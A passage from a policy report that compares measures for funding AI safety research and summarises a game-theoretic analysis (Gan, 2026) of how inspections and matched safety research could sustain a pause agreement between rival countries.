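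| Small research models (proposal) | Yes, one for each frontier model | Regulators, with fines and suspensions | About $93,000 each |
| Compute floor (proposal) | Yes, for as long as it applies | A regulator that inspects computing use | 25% of computing power in one example |

Most existing measures do not bind future contributions, and most of those that would are only proposals. The compute floor is the strongest because it grows with the industry, but it is also the most expensive and the easiest to evade by relabelling.

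### Matching safety research between countries

A floor in one country does not bind developers in another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines what would hold two rival countries to an agreement to pause the development of more capable AI while both continue their safety research. If only the leading country paused, the other would need about 12 months to close a six-month gap, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

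Either country might restart in secret. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to a country, restarting undetected 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country that is caught in time faces the open race, so restarting stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. If the other country has 12 months in which to notice and respond, inspections that would take 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme are enough to reach that chance.

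The time available to respond shrinks, however, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. Inspections must therefore become more intensive, and each country will pay for them only as long as they cost less than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. In the example, the cost exceeds 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the response time falls below 6.9 months.

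Gan then adds a commitment that both countries do the same amount of safety research, verified along with the pause. The follower would otherwise learn at half the leader's rate. Matching lowers the probability of a catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. When Gan applies a cut of that size to the game, cooperation becomes worth more and the reward for breaking out stays the same, so the agreement can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections would do more, extending it to month 31.8.

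Under this commitment, safety research works against crowding-out. The commitment lapses if either country breaks the agreement, so each country's research gives the other another reason to stay in. A shared stock of knowledge that anyone can use without contributing does not provide that reason.

The dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument and acknowledges that there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and control. Even with inspections, racing by both countries remains an equilibrium. The results are also much worse for closely matched rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original inspection cost no agreement could start. When Gan replaces the game's risks with the much higher ones in the scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the agreement cannot begin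 until month 6.1, after six months of safety research. Before then, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating.
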